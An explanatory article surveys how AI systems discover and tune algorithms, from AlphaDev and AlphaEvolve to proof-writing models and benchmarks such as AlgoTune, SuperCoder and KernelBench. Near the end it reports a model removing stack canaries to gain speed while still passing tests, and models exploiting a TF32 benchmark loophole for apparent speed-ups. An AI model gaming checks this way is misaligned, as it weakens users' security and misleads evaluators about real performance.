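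The proof covers programs with one spare register that load and store each number once. That condition may matter for sort 5, where Ullrich and Hack's programs have 33 instructions plus ten loads and stores. That total of 43 matches the version in LLVM's library, but AlphaDev's shortest program has 42. Either a program with 32 instructions plus ten loads and stores exists, or AlphaDev saved an instruction by using memory in a way their search could not.

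### Is 17 the minimum for sort 3?

Neri published programs for sort 3 with 14 and 15 instructions soon after Mankowitz and colleagues wrote that they had proved by brute force that none has fewer than 17. The brute-force check covered about 10³² programs and took more than three days, even with pruning.

The 14-instruction program loads A and B, then enters a loop that puts them in order and compares the larger one with C, which is still in memory. If C is at least as large, the program writes A and B to memory and stops. Otherwise it swaps C with the larger one and repeats the loop. For (3, 2, 1), the first pass turns A and B into 2 and 3, then swaps the 3 with the 1 in memory. The second pass puts 2 and 1 in order, and the program stops. The processor executes 20 instructions for this input and 10 for a list such as (1, 2, 3), which needs no swap.

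Neri's 15-instruction program has no loop or jump. It compares each pair of numbers, combines the three results into an index, and looks up in a table where each number belongs. The index starts at −1 if B < A and at 0 otherwise. For each of the comparisons C < B and C < A, the program doubles the index, then adds 1 if the comparison is true. If A, B and C are 3, 1 and 2, the index goes from −1 to −2 to −3. The table entries for −3 put A third, B first and C second, which gives 1, 2, 3.

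This program relies heavily on its 24-byte table, which doesn't count as instructions. It also needs instructions that do arithmetic with the result of a comparison, and it writes to memory locations that it calculates while running. AlphaDev built its fixed sorts using only copies, comparisons and conditional moves, so it couldn't have found either of Neri's programs.

Neri's examples therefore disprove the claim as Mankowitz and colleagues worded it, but not the narrower claim about branchless programs with those three kinds of instruction. Ullrich and Hack confirmed the narrower claim with their own search. The shortest such programs have 11 instructions, or 17 counting the three loads and three stores.

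The choice of instructions also affects speed. Most x86 processors have instructions that directly compute the smaller or larger of two numbers, so that a comparator takes three instructions instead of four. Ullrich and Hack ran their search with these as well and compared the results, in milliseconds:

| | Sort 3 | Sort 4 | Sort 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best program with conditional moves | 5.80 | 9.48 | 14.84 |
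| Ordinary network with minimum and maximum | 5.29 | 8.12 | 12.23 |
| Best program with minimum and maximum | 4.57 | 7.00 | 10.66 |

The ordinary networks in the middle row needed no search, yet took 9 to 18 percent less time to run than the best programs found with AlphaDev's instructions. Searching among programs with the new instructions cut the running time by another 13 to 14 percent, and the search took the notebook less than a minute for each size.

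## How do foundation models search for new algorithms?

Foundation models have found new algorithms in two ways. In some systems, a language model repeatedly rewrites programs while an evaluator checks and scores each version. This approach produced the 4 × 4 scheme with 48 multiplications. In 2026, models also began to find algorithms by writing mathematical proofs, without scores for intermediate attempts to guide them. In October, the second approach produced the first improvements in the exponent for two textbook problems that researchers had worked on for decades.

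### The evolutionary loop

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares the program-rewriting method to natural selection. A language model produces variations on the better programs found so far, and the evaluator, which the user usually supplies, measures their fitness. The best-known system of this kind is DeepMind's AlphaEvolve. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe its loop:

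1. The system picks a program from its database as the parent, and some others as inspiration.
2. It puts these programs into a prompt, with their scores and any background on the problem.
3. The language model proposes changes. Each one quotes a piece of the parent's code and gives a replacement.
4. The system applies the changes, and the evaluator runs the new program. Easy tests come first, so that a faulty program fails before it reaches the expensive ones.
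5. The new program enters the database with its scores and may appear in later prompts.

Always picking the program with the highest score would soon limit the search to variations on one idea, so the database keeps several populations that evolve partly separately and preserves good programs of different types. Novikov and colleagues found that scoring programs on several measures often improved results even when only one measure mattered. They suggest this is because programs that do well in different ways give the model more varied examples.

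Like the policy in AlphaTensor, the language model proposes changes that look promising. But its parameters stay fixed during the search. Everything the system learns about the problem is stored in the database and reaches the model only through the prompt.

Google DeepMind (2025) dates this work to 2023, when it first used language models to write functions that helped solve an open scientific problem. The system it used, FunSearch, could rewrite only one Python function of 10 to 20 lines. According to Novikov and colleagues, FunSearch used small models, did not benefit from larger ones and needed millions of samples. AlphaEvolve can rewrite hundreds of lines in any programming language, benefits from stronger models and needs only thousands of samples. Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, counts four mathematical problems on which FunSearch succeeded and thirteen on which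 AlphaEvolve did, in addition to matrix multiplication and some practical tasks at Google.

### Evolving the program that searches

For matrix multiplication, AlphaEvolve evolves a program that searches for schemes, rather than writing the schemes directly. Novikov and colleagues started it with a standard numerical optimisation method, which works roughly as follows. The program fills the lists u, v and w in each of R terms with random numbers, adds up the terms and measures how far the sum is from the matrix multiplication tensor T. It then adjusts all the numbers slightly to reduce this error, and repeats. For 4 × 4 matrices and R = 48, the program adjusts 48 × 48 = 2,304 numbers.

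Numerical optimisation tends to produce approximate schemes, so AlphaEvolve's evaluator rounds every number to the nearest whole or half number and accepts the scheme only if the rounded terms add up to T exactly. It runs each evolved program on several matrix sizes with several random starting points. The score depends on the fewest multiplications found for each size and on how many starting points led to that number, so a program can score higher by becoming more reliable, even before it finds a better scheme.

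Novikov and colleagues show one evolved program, which was the result of 15 successive changes. Among other things, the language model:

- added random noise to the numbers and to the target tensor, so that the search could escape from dead ends
- occasionally replaced some numbers with random ones
- penalised numbers that were far from whole or half numbers, increasing this penalty as the run progressed
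- shrank very large numbers, using a threshold that rose and fell every 2,000 steps.

The penalty deals with the old problem of approximate schemes. For example, it pulls a coefficient of 0.47 towards 0.5 during the search, while the other coefficients can still adjust.

Most of these changes are familiar techniques for training neural networks, so pretraining seems to have helped mainly by giving the model knowledge about optimisation rather than matrix multiplication. People also made an important choice in this example by starting from a program that already used complex numbers, which have the form x + yi with i² = −1. AlphaTensor's list of five whole numbers excluded complex numbers and halves.

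The same approach works for other mathematical objects. Novikov and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 problems. They often used it to evolve a program that had a fixed time, such as 1,000 seconds, to improve the best construction so far. AlphaEvolve matched the best known result in about 75 percent of cases and beat it in about 20 percent. In 11 dimensions, for instance, it fitted 593 equal spheres around a central one, one more than the previous record.

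### Which parts of AlphaEvolve matter?

Novikov and colleagues repeated the matrix search with one part of the system missing at a time. They tested versions in which:

- the model always received the original program, so good changes could not accumulate
- the prompt contained no background on the problem
- only the formula for the error could change, not the whole file
- a single small language model replaced the usual mix of a small and a large one
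- the model no longer helped to write its own instructions.

Every version did worse than the full system, averaged over three runs. On the sphere problem, the team repeated the tests of evolution and background and got the same result.

This is good evidence that the language model's quality and the accumulation of changes both matter. But Novikov and colleagues report an aggregate score, so we can't tell how many multiplications each part saved. They also did not test random code changes in place of the language model, or compare the evolved program with one that an expert had tuned using the same amount of computing. The experiment therefore does not show how much of the improvement required a foundation model.

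AlphaEvolve needs less custom setup for each new problem than AlphaTensor, which had a specialised network, generated examples and built-in symmetries, but it still needs a good description of the task. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people work with AlphaEvolve, reports that experts spent many months discovering hidden constraints and finding scores that led to valid solutions. For some matrix sizes, Novikov and colleagues also got better results by putting their own ideas into the starting program.

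### The matrix records

According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), DeepMind tested AlphaEvolve on 54 matrix sizes. It matched the best known number of multiplications for 38 and improved it for 14, which leaves two where it fell short. Six of the improvements saved a single multiplication on a rectangular shape. The table shows the other eight, with the exponent that follows from applying each scheme recursively:

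| Matrices | Previous record | AlphaEvolve | Exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 4 by 4 × 6 | 56 | 54 | 2.798 |
| 3 × 4 by 4 × 7 | 66 | 63 (complex) | 2.805 |
| 3 × 5 by 5 × 6 | 70 | 68 | 2.813 |
| 3 × 5 by 5 × 7 | 82 | 80 | 2.825 |
| 4 × 4 by 4 × 4 | 49 | 48 (complex) | 2.792 |
| 4 × 4 by 4 × 7 | 87 | 85 | 2.825 |
| 4 × 4 by 4 × 8 | 98 | 96 (complex) | 2.822 |
| 4 × 5 by 5 × 6 | 93 | 90 | 2.820 |

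A 4 × 8 matrix is two 4 × 4 matrices side by side, so the 96-multiplication result comes from using the 48-multiplication scheme twice and is not a separate discovery. For 3 × 3 and 5 × 5 matrices, AlphaEvolve only matched the existing records of 23 and 93 multiplications.

The 4 × 4 result attracted the most attention because nobody had improved on Strassen's scheme for this size in standard arithmetic since 1969. However, an older scheme by Smirnov, which Dumas and colleagues mention, gives a lower exponent of about 2.774 when applied recursively. It multiplies a 3 × 3 matrix by a 3 × 6 matrix with 40 multiplications.

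### Why an older method with 48 did not count

Anyone who only wanted to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of ordinary numbers could already do so with 48 multiplications. In 1968 the computer scientist Shmuel Winograd published a trick for sums of products:

x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ = (x₁ + y₂)(x₂ + y₁) − x₁x₂ − y₁y₂.

This replaces two multiplications with three, but x₁x₂ depends only on a row of the first matrix and y₁y₂ only on a column of the second, so the program can compute each of them once and reuse it. For 4 × 4 matrices, each of the 16 entries of the result needs two new products, which makes 32. Each of the four rows and four columns also needs two, which adds 16 for a total of 48.

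The trick works only if the order of multiplication does not matter. Multiplying out the bracket gives x₁x₂ + x₁y₁ + y₂x₂ + y₂y₁. To get the right answer, y₂x₂ must equal x₂y₂ and y₂y₁ must equal y₁y₂. That holds for numbers but usually not for matrices, so the x's and y's cannot stand for blocks of a larger matrix.

Without blocks, the method can't be applied recursively, so it can't lower the exponent. It also isn't a decomposition of the tensor T, because it multiplies entries of the first matrix with each other, whereas every term of a scheme multiplies a combination of a's by a combination of b's. Novikov and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that methods with fewer than 49 multiplications existed, and exclude them for these reasons.

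### Removing the complex numbers

AlphaEvolve's scheme can be applied to blocks, but its complex coefficients make it awkward for ordinary matrices. Multiplying two complex numbers takes at least three ordinary multiplications, so 48 complex products could require up to 144. This matters less in a recursive calculation, because the program can treat all numbers as complex from the start and apply the extra factor only once, when it reaches single numbers. The exponent stays at 2.792, but the total number of multiplications can be up to three times as large.

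An algorithm sometimes appears to need complex coefficients when it doesn't. Dumas and colleagues illustrate this with Strassen's scheme for 2 × 2 matrices. If we multiply the second row of the first matrix by −i, apply Strassen's scheme, and multiply the second row of the result by i, the two factors cancel and the answer is correct. But Strassen's first product has changed from (a₁ + a₄)(b₁ + b₄) to (a₁ − i·a₄)(b₁ + b₄).

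The question was whether AlphaEvolve's scheme was also an ordinary scheme in disguise. More generally, one can choose three invertible matrices U, V and W and use the identity

AB = U · (U⁻¹AV) · (V⁻¹BW) · W⁻¹.

This is a change of basis, so applying a scheme to the two bracketed matrices and converting the result back leaves the number of multiplications unchanged. Dumas and colleagues studied the symmetries of AlphaEvolve's scheme, meaning the choices of U, V and W that only rearrange its 48 terms. They found another choice of U, V and W that turned every complex coefficient into an ordinary fraction. They also removed the complex numbers from the 63-multiplication scheme in the table. The catalogue at the University of Lille lists 64 symmetries for the new version of the 48-term scheme.

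AlphaEvolve may not have been the first to reach 48. Dumas and colleagues note that an earlier publication had announced a similar result.

*A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices* (2026) presents another version that uses fractions and 48 multiplications, with smaller rounding errors both in theory and in tests. It needs about 12.1 · n^2.7925 operations, about 12 percent more than the 10.8 · n^2.7925 needed by the first version with fractions.

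Nobody has found a scheme for multiplying 4×4 matrices with 47 multiplications, except in arithmetic modulo 2. Epoch AI's *The Rank of the 4×4 Matrix-Multiplication Tensor* presents finding one as a challenge for AI systems and says 48 is unlikely to be the minimum. It also warns that more computing power alone might produce a solution, without any new mathematical insight.

### Improving a proof's parameters

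AlphaEvolve has also helped to lower the exponent for very large matrices. For 40 years, every improvement relied on the laser method, which builds multiplication algorithms indirectly out of a special tensor. The latest form of the method has many adjustable parameters, and any permitted setting proves an upper bound on the exponent, so the bound can serve as a score.

Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve*, used this to lower the bound from 2.371339 to 2.371177. They first designed an optimiser that could handle 7 million parameters instead of 25,000, and AlphaEvolve then refined it. About 60 percent of the improvement came from the human-designed version and 40 percent came from AlphaEvolve's changes. This division of credit is unusually clear, although AlphaEvolve's part came last, when further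 gains may have been harder.

*A faster matrix multiplication algorithm through structured optimization* (Zadeh, 2026) lowered the bound further in early October, to 2.37115924. For matrices with a million rows, this means about 0.02 percent fewer operations than with Dupont and colleagues' exponent, even ignoring constant factors. OpenAI's bound of 9/4, also from October, lowered the exponent by another 0.12, about 700 times as much as the work with AlphaEvolve had. Using a score to tune an existing proof technique cannot easily lead to a different technique.

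### Using fewer samples

AlphaEvolve's code was not public, so other groups built their own versions. *ShinkaEvolve* (2025) aims to waste fewer samples. It uses three main changes:

- It chooses parents in a way that balances proven programs against less explored ones.
- It rejects new code that is too similar to what it already has, before spending time on an evaluation.
- It tracks which of several language models has recently produced useful changes and uses that model more often.

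With these changes, ShinkaEvolve beat AlphaEvolve at packing circles to maximize the sum of their radii, a problem on which AlphaEvolve had set a record.

Results on one problem are weak evidence of which system is best. *CodeEvolve* (2025) compared the program of the same name, which is also open-source, with other systems on nine problems. CodeEvolve matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five. It also beat two other open-source systems, ShinkaEvolve and OpenEvolve, on six when all three had the same budget. The comparison with the open-source systems is fairer because AlphaEvolve's results came from different language models and an unknown amount of computing.

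### Training the model during the search

In all the systems described so far, the language model stays the same throughout the search. If it is bad at a certain kind of problem, the prompt can only partly make up for that. Several newer systems also train the model on the problem while it tries to solve it. This restores the learning step in AlphaTensor's loop, but starts with a pretrained model instead of a new network.

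*ThetaEvolve* (2025) searches for new algorithms with a single open model, which can have as few as 8 billion parameters. The model proposes a change to a program, an evaluator scores the result, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring changes more likely. The 8-billion-parameter model improved the best known results on circle packing and on an inequality from mathematical analysis.

In experiments with two models and four problems, search with training consistently gave better results than the same search without it. The trained models also made faster progress on problems they had not trained on, so they had apparently learned something general about improving programs rather than just memorising good solutions to one problem.

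*Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026) changes the goal of training. Ordinary reinforcement learning optimises the average score, but a discovery needs only one excellent solution, however bad the other attempts are. AlphaTensor's designers made its tree search favour risky moves for the same reason. The new method, TTT-Discover, trains on a single problem, with a learning objective and search procedure designed to find one excellent solution. Using an open model, it set new records on almost every problem its designers tried, and it did better than ThetaEvolve with the same model and computing budget.

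However, more training is not always better. TTT-Discover uses about 50 training steps, but in the code-generation experiments of *Surprisal-Guided Selection* (2026), one or two steps worked best. Further training made results worse because the model concentrated on too few kinds of solution. Most attempts at those tasks receive an informative score, so longer training may still help where good scores are rare, as they often are in the search for new algorithms.

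*CURIO* (October 2026) tries to keep the language model exploring. A second model predicts how the language model's internal state will change as it writes. Where the prediction is wrong, the language model gets an extra reward, but only for words it had ranked as unlikely. This is meant to make it try unusual ideas more often while still optimizing for the main score.

Most of the published records from these systems are for packings and inequalities, so they are only indirect evidence about how well the systems find faster algorithms. The same methods should work wherever an evaluator can score a program, but many algorithms are hard to score this way.

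### Two problems that seemed stuck

The most surprising algorithms of late 2026 came from models that wrote proofs. These algorithms address two problems that most computer science students study early.

3SUM is the problem of deciding whether any three of n given numbers add up to zero. The usual method sorts the numbers and then, for each one, scans the rest from both ends for two that bring the sum to zero, which takes about n² steps. All-pairs shortest paths, or APSP, is the problem of finding the length of the shortest route between every two points in a network. The textbook method checks, for every pair, whether a detour through each other point would be shorter, which takes about n³ steps.

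Researchers had found ways to speed up both methods slightly but could not lower the exponents 2 and 3, and many came to believe that this was impossible. They also proved that many other problems were at least as hard, so a fast algorithm for any of these would give a fast algorithm for 3SUM or APSP. The Computational Complexity blog post *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) includes notes from two years earlier that give the main reason for believing the exponents could not be lowered, which was that many people had tried and failed. For the more famous question of whether P equals NP, there is also a theorem that a fast algorithm for one problem would solve a vast class of others, but no comparable theorem supported the beliefs about 3SUM and APSP.

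Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026), in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, showed that the belief was wrong. Their algorithms take about n^1.9992 steps for 3SUM and n^2.9995 for APSP. An internal version of Anthropic's model Claude found the underlying algorithm and wrote a proof, and the two researchers then simplified, clarified and strengthened the argument and worked out further consequences. Claude also checked the main results in the proof language Lean.

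### How the new algorithm works

The central step is again a matrix multiplication. Suppose there are two groups of N sets, all drawn from the same D items, where D is much smaller than N. The task is to count the items that certain pairs of sets, one from each group, have in common. If one matrix records the contents of the first group and another those of the second, their product contains the count for every pair. Earlier researchers had shown how to turn 3SUM and APSP into many tasks of this kind, in which only a small share of the pairs matters.

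There were two obvious ways to do it. If there are N²/√D wanted pairs, comparing each one separately, at D steps each, takes about N²√D steps. Fast matrix multiplication takes about N² steps but also computes the unwanted entries. The new algorithm takes about N²/D^0.063 steps, fewer than writing down the full product would take.

Applied recursively, Strassen's scheme forms a tree with seven branches at every step. The new algorithm is also recursive, but it uses a formula Arnold Schönhage published in 1981, which computes two small matrix products at once with ten multiplications. It follows a branch only if one of the wanted entries depends on it, and skips the rest.

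Alman and Vassilevska Williams show that with Schönhage's formula, many entries of the product share most of their branches, and the wanted entries together need only a small part of the tree. Without this overlap, even a few entries might have required nearly the whole tree, because each depends on many branches. The additions that prepare the multiplications don't cancel out the saving, because each depends on only one of the two matrices, so the program can do them once and reuse the results.

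All the ingredients were decades old, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches with other formulas, without success. Claude found a combination that worked, drawing heavily on published work. AlphaTensor, by contrast, started without any known schemes.

An evolutionary search with an evaluator would have had trouble finding this result. The advantage appears only for enormous inputs, so running a candidate program would not have shown whether its exponent was slightly below 2. A proof checker can confirm a finished proof but gives little indication of whether a partial one is on the right track. Once a proof exists, its exponent can serve as a score, as it did in the work on the laser method. Alman and Vassilevska Williams report that they and Claude found slightly better exponents, but left them out because the algorithms were much more complicated.

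### What the new exponents mean for running code

These results give no reason to expect faster route planning. For a billion numbers, n^0.0008 is about 1.017, so the new 3SUM exponent would save less than 2 percent of the steps even if every constant factor were the same. Halving the number of steps would require a list of about 10³⁷⁶ numbers for 3SUM, or a network of about 10⁶⁰² points for APSP.

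The constant factors differ. Alman and Vassilevska Williams call them "enormous" and say the algorithms may be impractical in their current form. The central theorem also requires N to be at least D¹⁸. With only ten items (D = 10), each side must have at least 10¹⁸ sets, and the factor D^0.063 is only 1.16. By comparison, AlphaTensor's schemes and AlphaDev's sorting routines save little, but they run on existing computers.

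The results matter more for what researchers can now try to find. An engineer who failed to find a much faster method for one of the related problems could previously cite 3SUM or APSP as a good reason to stop, but no longer can. The proofs that connected the problems also work in the other direction, so they extend the speedup to many of them, including the knapsack problem (choosing the most valuable items that fit a weight limit) and tree edit distance, which biologists use to compare RNA structures.

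Other problems are known only to be at least as hard as 3SUM or APSP, so the faster algorithms for those two don't give faster ones for them. One example is deciding whether any three of n points in a plane lie on a line. This might still need about n² steps, but there is now less evidence that it does. Alman and Vassilevska Williams also leave open whether 3SUM and APSP have simpler and more practical algorithms.

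An even larger theoretical result followed three weeks later. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether n true-or-false variables can be set to satisfy every condition on a list, where each condition involves at most three variables. Trying every combination takes about 2ⁿ steps. Faster methods existed, but they still took exponential time, which was unavoidable under the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

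Anthropic's *A 2^{o(n)} Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refutes this hypothesis. For any base b greater than 1, the new algorithm takes fewer than b^n steps once n is large enough. It can also count the solutions. An internal Claude model discovered the algorithm, and the proof has a Lean version. Anthropic labels the text as mainly AI-generated and says people understand only parts of it.

The practical value is even smaller than for 3SUM. The algorithm beats trying every combination only when there are more than 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ variables, according to the news report *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture* (Voss, 2026). The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms, so no computer could store such a problem.

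## How do foundation models tune known algorithms to a task?

Tuning an algorithm means keeping its underlying method and choosing, combining or adapting implementations of it for particular inputs, hardware or software libraries. Strassen discovered a scheme for multiplying matrices, and engineers tune it when they decide how many times to apply it on a given chip before switching to ordinary multiplication. Discovery and tuning can overlap, as they did in AlphaTensor's search for schemes that ran fast on one chip.

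Programmers can speed up a known algorithm by calling a faster library routine, compiling code that would otherwise be interpreted line by line, or vectorising it, which means replacing a loop over single numbers with one operation on a whole array. Foundation models' training data contains many examples of these standard tricks. The models usually apply them in an evolutionary loop like AlphaEvolve's, where the model proposes changes and an evaluator checks and times the results. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), people have to provide task instructions, a first program and an evaluator for such a run. Tuning has a warm start because the first program already works.

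### AlgoTune

Press and colleagues introduced AlgoTune, a benchmark for this kind of work, in 2025. According to Epoch AI, it has 154 tasks from mathematics, physics, computer science and machine learning, such as compressing files, encrypting data and factorising matrices. Each task has a reference solver from a popular library such as SciPy, a collection of numerical routines for Python. The model edits the code, runs it and measures how long each part takes, until it has spent a fixed budget. Its result is the fastest version that passes the correctness tests.

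The overall score is the harmonic mean of the speed-ups, so a few very large ones barely raise it. For three tasks with speed-ups of 1, 1 and 100, the ordinary average is 34, but the harmonic mean is 3 / (1 + 1 + 0.01), or about 1.5.

Recent scores are modest. *SEDIMA* (October 2026) adds a memory of lessons from other problems to OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve. It reports mean scores between 1.64 and 1.77, which means the tuned programs took on average 56 to 61 percent of the reference solver's time. Each run could test only 100 candidate programs, so a larger budget might well give higher scores.

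Models also fail on some tasks. Stanford AIMS's *AlgoTune*, which collects results for 18 models, counts a task as solved if the final program is at least as fast as the reference. Even by this low standard, it lists the benchmark as not yet saturated.

### From a library call to tuned code

A least-squares problem shows what such tuning can look like. Given a table A of measurements and a list b of results, the task is to find the list x that brings Ax as close as possible to b, measured by the sum of the squared differences. *RL4RLA* (2026) gave AlgoTune's agent custom tasks of this type, with SciPy's general least-squares routine as the reference. The code below shows that call and one way an experienced programmer might tune it:

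```
# reference
x = scipy.linalg.lstsq(A, b)[0]

# tuned
x = scipy.linalg.solve(A.T @ A, A.T @ b, assume_a="pos")
```

The tuned version multiplies both sides by the transpose of A (the table with its rows and columns swapped), which leaves one equation per unknown. To fit a line s + t·x through the points (0, 1), (1, 3) and (2, 4), for instance, it solves

3s + 3t = 8 and 3s + 5t = 11,

which gives t = 1.5 and s ≈ 1.17. With 10,000 measurements and 100 unknowns, only 100 equations remain. Setting them up takes about 100 million operations and solving them takes less than a million. The reference routine needs roughly twice as many in total, because it works on the full table in a more careful way.

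That care matters for difficult inputs. Suppose A has the columns (1, ε, 0) and (1, 0, ε), with ε = 10⁻⁹. Multiplying A by its transpose produces the entry 1 + 10⁻¹⁸, which a computer that keeps 16 digits rounds to 1. The two equations then become identical, so they no longer have a unique solution, although the reference routine can still solve the problem. The tuned code is therefore a good replacement only if the inputs are well behaved, and the evaluator has to test difficult inputs if they matter.

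Both versions use methods that have been in textbooks for decades. A different kind of algorithm would combine the 10,000 equations at random into a few hundred and solve those, which gives an approximate answer with less work. *RL4RLA* studies how to discover such randomised methods and uses AlgoTune's agent for comparison. Every solver the agent found was dense and deterministic, meaning it processed full tables of numbers and used no randomness. But the agent used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and had only 20 attempts per task, so this is weak evidence about what newer models would do.

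*A Systematic Survey on Large Language Models for Evolutionary Optimization* (2025) also found that algorithms written by language models commonly recombined established techniques, such as vectorisation and local search, and did not introduce new principles. This may not matter to someone who only needs faster code.

### AlphaEvolve at Google

Google has used AlphaEvolve to tune its own systems, where small percentages are worth a lot. One task was to decide which machine in a data centre should run each new job. A machine can run out of processors while it still has plenty of free memory, which then goes to waste. Novikov and colleagues had AlphaEvolve rewrite the function that ranks the available machines. If a job needs a fraction c of a machine's free processors and a fraction m of its free memory, the new function gives that machine the score

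−(c + m + m/c + c/m).

Consider a job that needs 2 processors and 8 gigabytes of memory. A machine with 8 processors and 32 gigabytes free has c = m = 0.25 and scores −2.5. A machine with 8 processors and 160 gigabytes free has c = 0.25 and m = 0.05, and scores −5.5. The first machine scores higher because the job takes the same fraction of its free processors and free memory.

Novikov and colleagues tested the function in a simulator on recent workloads unseen by the search, then deployed it in all of Google's data centres. It recovers an average of 0.7 percent of the company's computing resources. They report that the function performed better than a deep reinforcement learning approach, and that engineers could read, debug and predict it more easily. This is one of the few direct comparisons of the two approaches on a practical task, but they give no figures for the reinforcement learning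 version.

AlphaEvolve also tuned a matrix multiplication kernel, a small program for an AI chip, that Google uses to train its Gemini models. The kernel cuts large matrices into tiles, and the best tile size depends on the shapes of the matrices and on details of the chip. AlphaEvolve wrote a rule for choosing the size. Its search used half of a collection of real matrix shapes, and the other half was used to test the result. The kernel ran 23 percent faster on average with the new rule than with the experts' rule, which cut Gemini's training time by 1 percent. These figures imply that the kernel had taken up only about 5 percent of training time.

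AlphaEvolve also edited compiler-optimised code for a transformer's attention operation. It sped up the central kernel by 32 percent and the steps before and after it by 15 percent.

Of the three tasks, only changing the attention code could produce wrong answers. The scheduling function only ranks machines that can run the job, and the tiling rule does not change the calculation. For the attention code, the evaluator compared each new version with the original on random inputs, and experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for every possible input.

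The savings in labour may matter as much as the savings in running time. Novikov and colleagues write that tuning the matrix kernel took days instead of several months of engineering, although Google DeepMind's announcement of the same work gives weeks rather than months. In a May 2026 update, Novikov and colleagues reported that AlphaEvolve took two days to find better rules for managing a cache (a small, fast store for frequently used data), while earlier human work had taken months. It also reduced the extra data that Google's database Spanner writes by 20 percent. Outside Google, the payment company Klarna used AlphaEvolve to double the training speed of one of its largest models. These are selected successes, and the update does not report how often AlphaEvolve failed to improve a program.

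### Assembly code

The closest match to AlphaDev's task is superoptimisation, the search for the fastest possible version of a given program. *SuperCoder* (Wei, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) tested 23 language models on it. The models received C programs from programming contests, along with the assembly code that the compiler gcc produced at its highest standard optimisation setting, and had to write faster assembly. The programs averaged 130 lines and contained loops, whereas AlphaDev's sort 3 has 17 instructions.

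Most models failed, usually because their code did not work. GPT-4o's code compiled for 81 percent of the 200 test programs but passed all the tests for only 5 percent. It often left out instructions that set up memory, or called functions without preparing their inputs. The best model, Claude Opus 4, passed all the tests for 51.5 percent of the programs and had an average speed-up of 1.43. The average counts a program that failed or ran slower as 1, because a user could keep the compiler's version.

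Wei and colleagues then trained a smaller model, Qwen2.5-Coder with 7 billion parameters, by reinforcement learning on 7,872 other programs. The reward was 0 if any test failed and otherwise equalled the speed-up. The trained model, SuperCoder, did about as well as Claude Opus 4 on average:

| | Passed all tests | Median speed-up | Average speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder, before training | 61.4% | 1.00 | 1.10 |
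| SuperCoder, after training | 95.0% | 1.35 | 1.46 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 51.5% | 1.58 | 1.43 |

The medians suggest that training mainly made the small model reliable. Claude Opus 4 failed on almost half the programs but made larger gains where it succeeded. Generating eight versions of each program and keeping the fastest correct one raised SuperCoder's average to 1.93.

SuperCoder depends heavily on the compiler's assembly code. When Wei and colleagues gave it only the C source, it produced no program that compiled. AlphaDev starts from an empty program, but its task is much smaller.

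The tests also leave more room for error than those for AlphaDev's fixed sorts, because no finite set of tests can prove a general program with loops correct. Wei and colleagues' tests executed 96 percent of the lines in the evaluation programs. However, one of the nine types of change they found in Claude Opus 4's code was removing stack canaries, values that a program checks to detect whether something has overwritten its memory. A program without them runs faster and still passes ordinary tests, but is less secure. Wei and colleagues could not determine how much each type of change contributed to the speed-up.

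### GPT-4 and the missing instruction

Shortly after the AlphaDev paper appeared in June 2023, the computer scientist Dimitris Papailiopoulos reported on Twitter that GPT-4 had found the same saving in sort 3 without any reinforcement learning. It had suggested deleting the instruction that copies S into P.

GPT-4 probably had not memorised the answer, because OpenAI has said that most of the model's training data ended in September 2021, and LLVM accepted AlphaDev's code in April 2022. But GPT-4 could delete the instruction only because the prompt included the program that contained it. That program already specified the sorting method, the order of the comparisons and the use of the registers, all of which AlphaDev had to find for itself.

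After that, little searching remains. Justine's published code marks the one copy that AlphaDev removed, and deleting that copy alone leaves a correct program. There are only 18 ways to delete one instruction from an 18-instruction program. Testing each on the 13 possible orders takes 234 short runs, which a computer can finish in well under a second.

Even so, the deletion is correct only if the first conditional move after the deleted copy also applies when the two values compared are equal. If its condition were "greater than" instead of "greater than or equal to", the shortened program would turn (2, 1, 1) into (2, 1, 2), although the full 18-instruction program would still be correct. A person or a test has to check this condition, because a plausible explanation of the deletion could omit it.

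The fair comparison for GPT-4 is therefore AlphaDev-S with a warm start, which took less than a second. Papailiopoulos also knew the right answer in advance, and we can't tell from one successful conversation how often GPT-4 would have found it. The report is still evidence that a general model could do useful tuning without being trained for the task.

### GPU kernels

Much of the work on tuning with language models concerns kernels for graphics chips (GPUs), which run most AI models. A common trick is fusion, which combines several kernels into one. For example, a program might multiply two matrices, add a number to every entry and then set the negative entries to zero. If each step has its own kernel, each kernel writes its results to memory and the next one reads them back. A fused kernel does all three steps and writes only once.

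*KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) contains 250 tasks of this kind. In each, the model has to replace a working program in PyTorch, a neural network library, with faster code. Level 1 contains single operations, Level 2 short sequences and Level 3 whole networks. Early in 2025, the best models beat PyTorch on the first attempt in 12, 36 and 12 percent of tasks at Levels 1, 2 and 3, according to a summary in *AutoSci* (2026). Ten rounds of feedback raised the Level 2 figure for the model DeepSeek-R1 from 36 to 72 percent.

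By May 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 appeared to be well ahead of PyTorch, with an average speed-up of 1.43 under the usual rules. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *KernelBench-Verified*, found that this lead disappeared under stricter ones. Modern Nvidia chips can multiply matrices much faster if they round the inputs to a shorter format, TF32. PyTorch users can turn this on with one line of code, but the usual comparison leaves it off. A model could therefore gain a large speed-up just by calling Nvidia's standard library with TF32 on. Zhang and colleagues turned it on for PyTorch too and added hidden correctness tests. GPT-5.5's average then fell to 0.88, and no model reached 1 on any level:

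| Average speed-up, stricter rules | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
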